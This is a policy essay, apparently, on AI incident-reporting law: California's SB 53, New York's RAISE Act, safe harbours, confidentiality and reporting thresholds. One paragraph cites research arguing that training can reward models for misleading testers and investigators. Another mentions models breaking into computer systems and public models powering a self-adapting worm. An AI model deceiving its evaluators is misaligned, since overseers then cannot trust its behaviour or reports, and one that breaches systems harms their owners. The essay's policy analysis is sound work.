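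OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements and wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. This fits the collective-action account, because OpenAI had already been harmed by the exposure of its own incidents and was spending heavily on monitoring, so it stood to gain if its rivals had to look for the same kinds of incidents.

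California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and baseline standards set by the state instead of by companies. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also mentions two recently signed laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of AI auditors.

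The recommendations are not yet law. A duty to report framework breaches has two main weaknesses, because developers make different promises and outsiders can't see whether they keep them. Baseline standards and independent checks could together fix both weaknesses, while wider incident reporting on its own would not fix either.

### What a safe harbour would need to protect

Safe harbours matter most where the law also punishes the lapse itself. Suppose that in the two-developer game the state fines a developer 10 for any lapse it learns about, the exposure risk is 10%, and the rival reports its own lapse. A developer that reports loses 2 from disclosure and 10 from the fine, for a total of 12. A silent developer has a 10% chance of losing 20, for an average loss of 2. An additional penalty for silence would have to exceed 100 to make reporting the better choice. If the state waives the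 fine for prompt reports, a developer expects to lose 2 either way, so any additional penalty for silence is enough.

SB 53 does not waive the fine for a developer that reports breaking its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, and a court might be lenient with a developer that reports itself, but the developer can't count on that. Even a guaranteed waiver would save a leading developer very little, since the maximum fine is $1 million.

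A more valuable promise would be that officials and private plaintiffs can't use the report itself as evidence. A frank report would then be much less useful to a plaintiff. They could still use the developer's logs and emails, so reporting a lapse wouldn't make other evidence of it unusable. The report could also still alert investigators to a lapse they hadn't known about, unless the agency that received it had to keep it from them.

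No state can offer complete protection. California can limit its own fines, but not an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, a lawsuit in Texas or a demand from the EU. Congress could bind federal agencies and override state claims, but developers would still face foreign regulators and their customers' reactions.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which lapses to forgive. A safe harbour that covered everything could let a company knowingly release a dangerous model and then escape punishment by confessing. One that excluded all serious lapses would mostly attract reports of trivial ones, much as the Environmental Protection Agency's policy did. GovAI sensibly suggests a pilot, since nobody knows where to draw the line. The pilot could begin with near misses and process errors that developers find themselves, on condition that they report promptly, preserve the evidence and fix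 the cause. Outside auditors could then check whether participants were reporting their more serious lapses or only the embarrassing but harmless ones.

### Objections to broader duties

The Frontier Model Forum fears that broad duties would overwhelm regulators with minor cases. There could be many cases, since companies and researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents by late September. But officials could treat thousands of posts on one wiki as a single incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting effort to the severity of the incident. A developer would send a simple notice of an urgent case and a fuller report after dealing with it, and could put many lesser events into periodic reports. Regulators would need enough skilled staff to read all these reports, and that is probably a bigger constraint than the number of reports.

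Penalties may also discourage companies from looking for lapses. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have anything to report. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for one, companies have a reason to skip it or do it badly. Requirements to monitor models and keep logs would reduce this incentive, as would lighter penalties for lapses that a developer discovers on its own.

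Even good monitoring might miss some incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists lack reliable ways to minimise this. They also think the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

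Another problem is that confidentiality leaves public blame uneven. Suppose five developers each send California a confidential report of the same fault, and then an outsider discovers the fault at one of them. That company looks careless to the public and its customers, while the other four look careful, even though regulators know that all five had the fault. According to CalMatters (2025), California's reports are exempt from public records requests, and even the copies that reach legislators may be redacted. An anonymised annual summary can't correct the public's impression.

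Publishing every report immediately would solve that problem but create others. Rivals could learn about a developer's progress, attackers could learn about an unfixed flaw, and companies would write more guarded reports. As a reasonable compromise, regulators could receive the full report quickly and publish a short version, with the developer's name, after a fixed delay. If all five reports appeared on the same day, no developer would stand out for having been honest. Arnold and Llerena add that public discussion is useful because many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI's competitors.

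Critics also suspect that large developers want rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" by making competitors spend more on staff and monitoring. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules. The objection is much stronger against mandatory monitoring than against mandatory reporting. An incident report under SB 53 requires four pieces of information, while OpenAI says its new safeguards have required substantial engineering work and delayed research. Lawmakers could limit the expensive duties to the largest developers, as SB 53 does with its frameworks and fines. In New York, large developers will also pay to run the new office.

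Any threshold leaves out some developers. Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power misses dangerous agents built on smaller models, and that developers of freely downloadable models often can't see what users do with them. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. They want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including companies that deploy models.

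These gaps matter a great deal for public safety but less for the collective-action problem among frontier developers, because the laws can cover most of the companies that compete with one another for customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their other large competitors train very large models and sell them in California, New York and Europe. Foreign developers are a more serious exception. The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, which could include a Chinese model. But the state would struggle to inspect records in Beijing or collect a fine there. If such a company competed closely with American developers, a state law couldn't remove the advantage it gained by staying silent.
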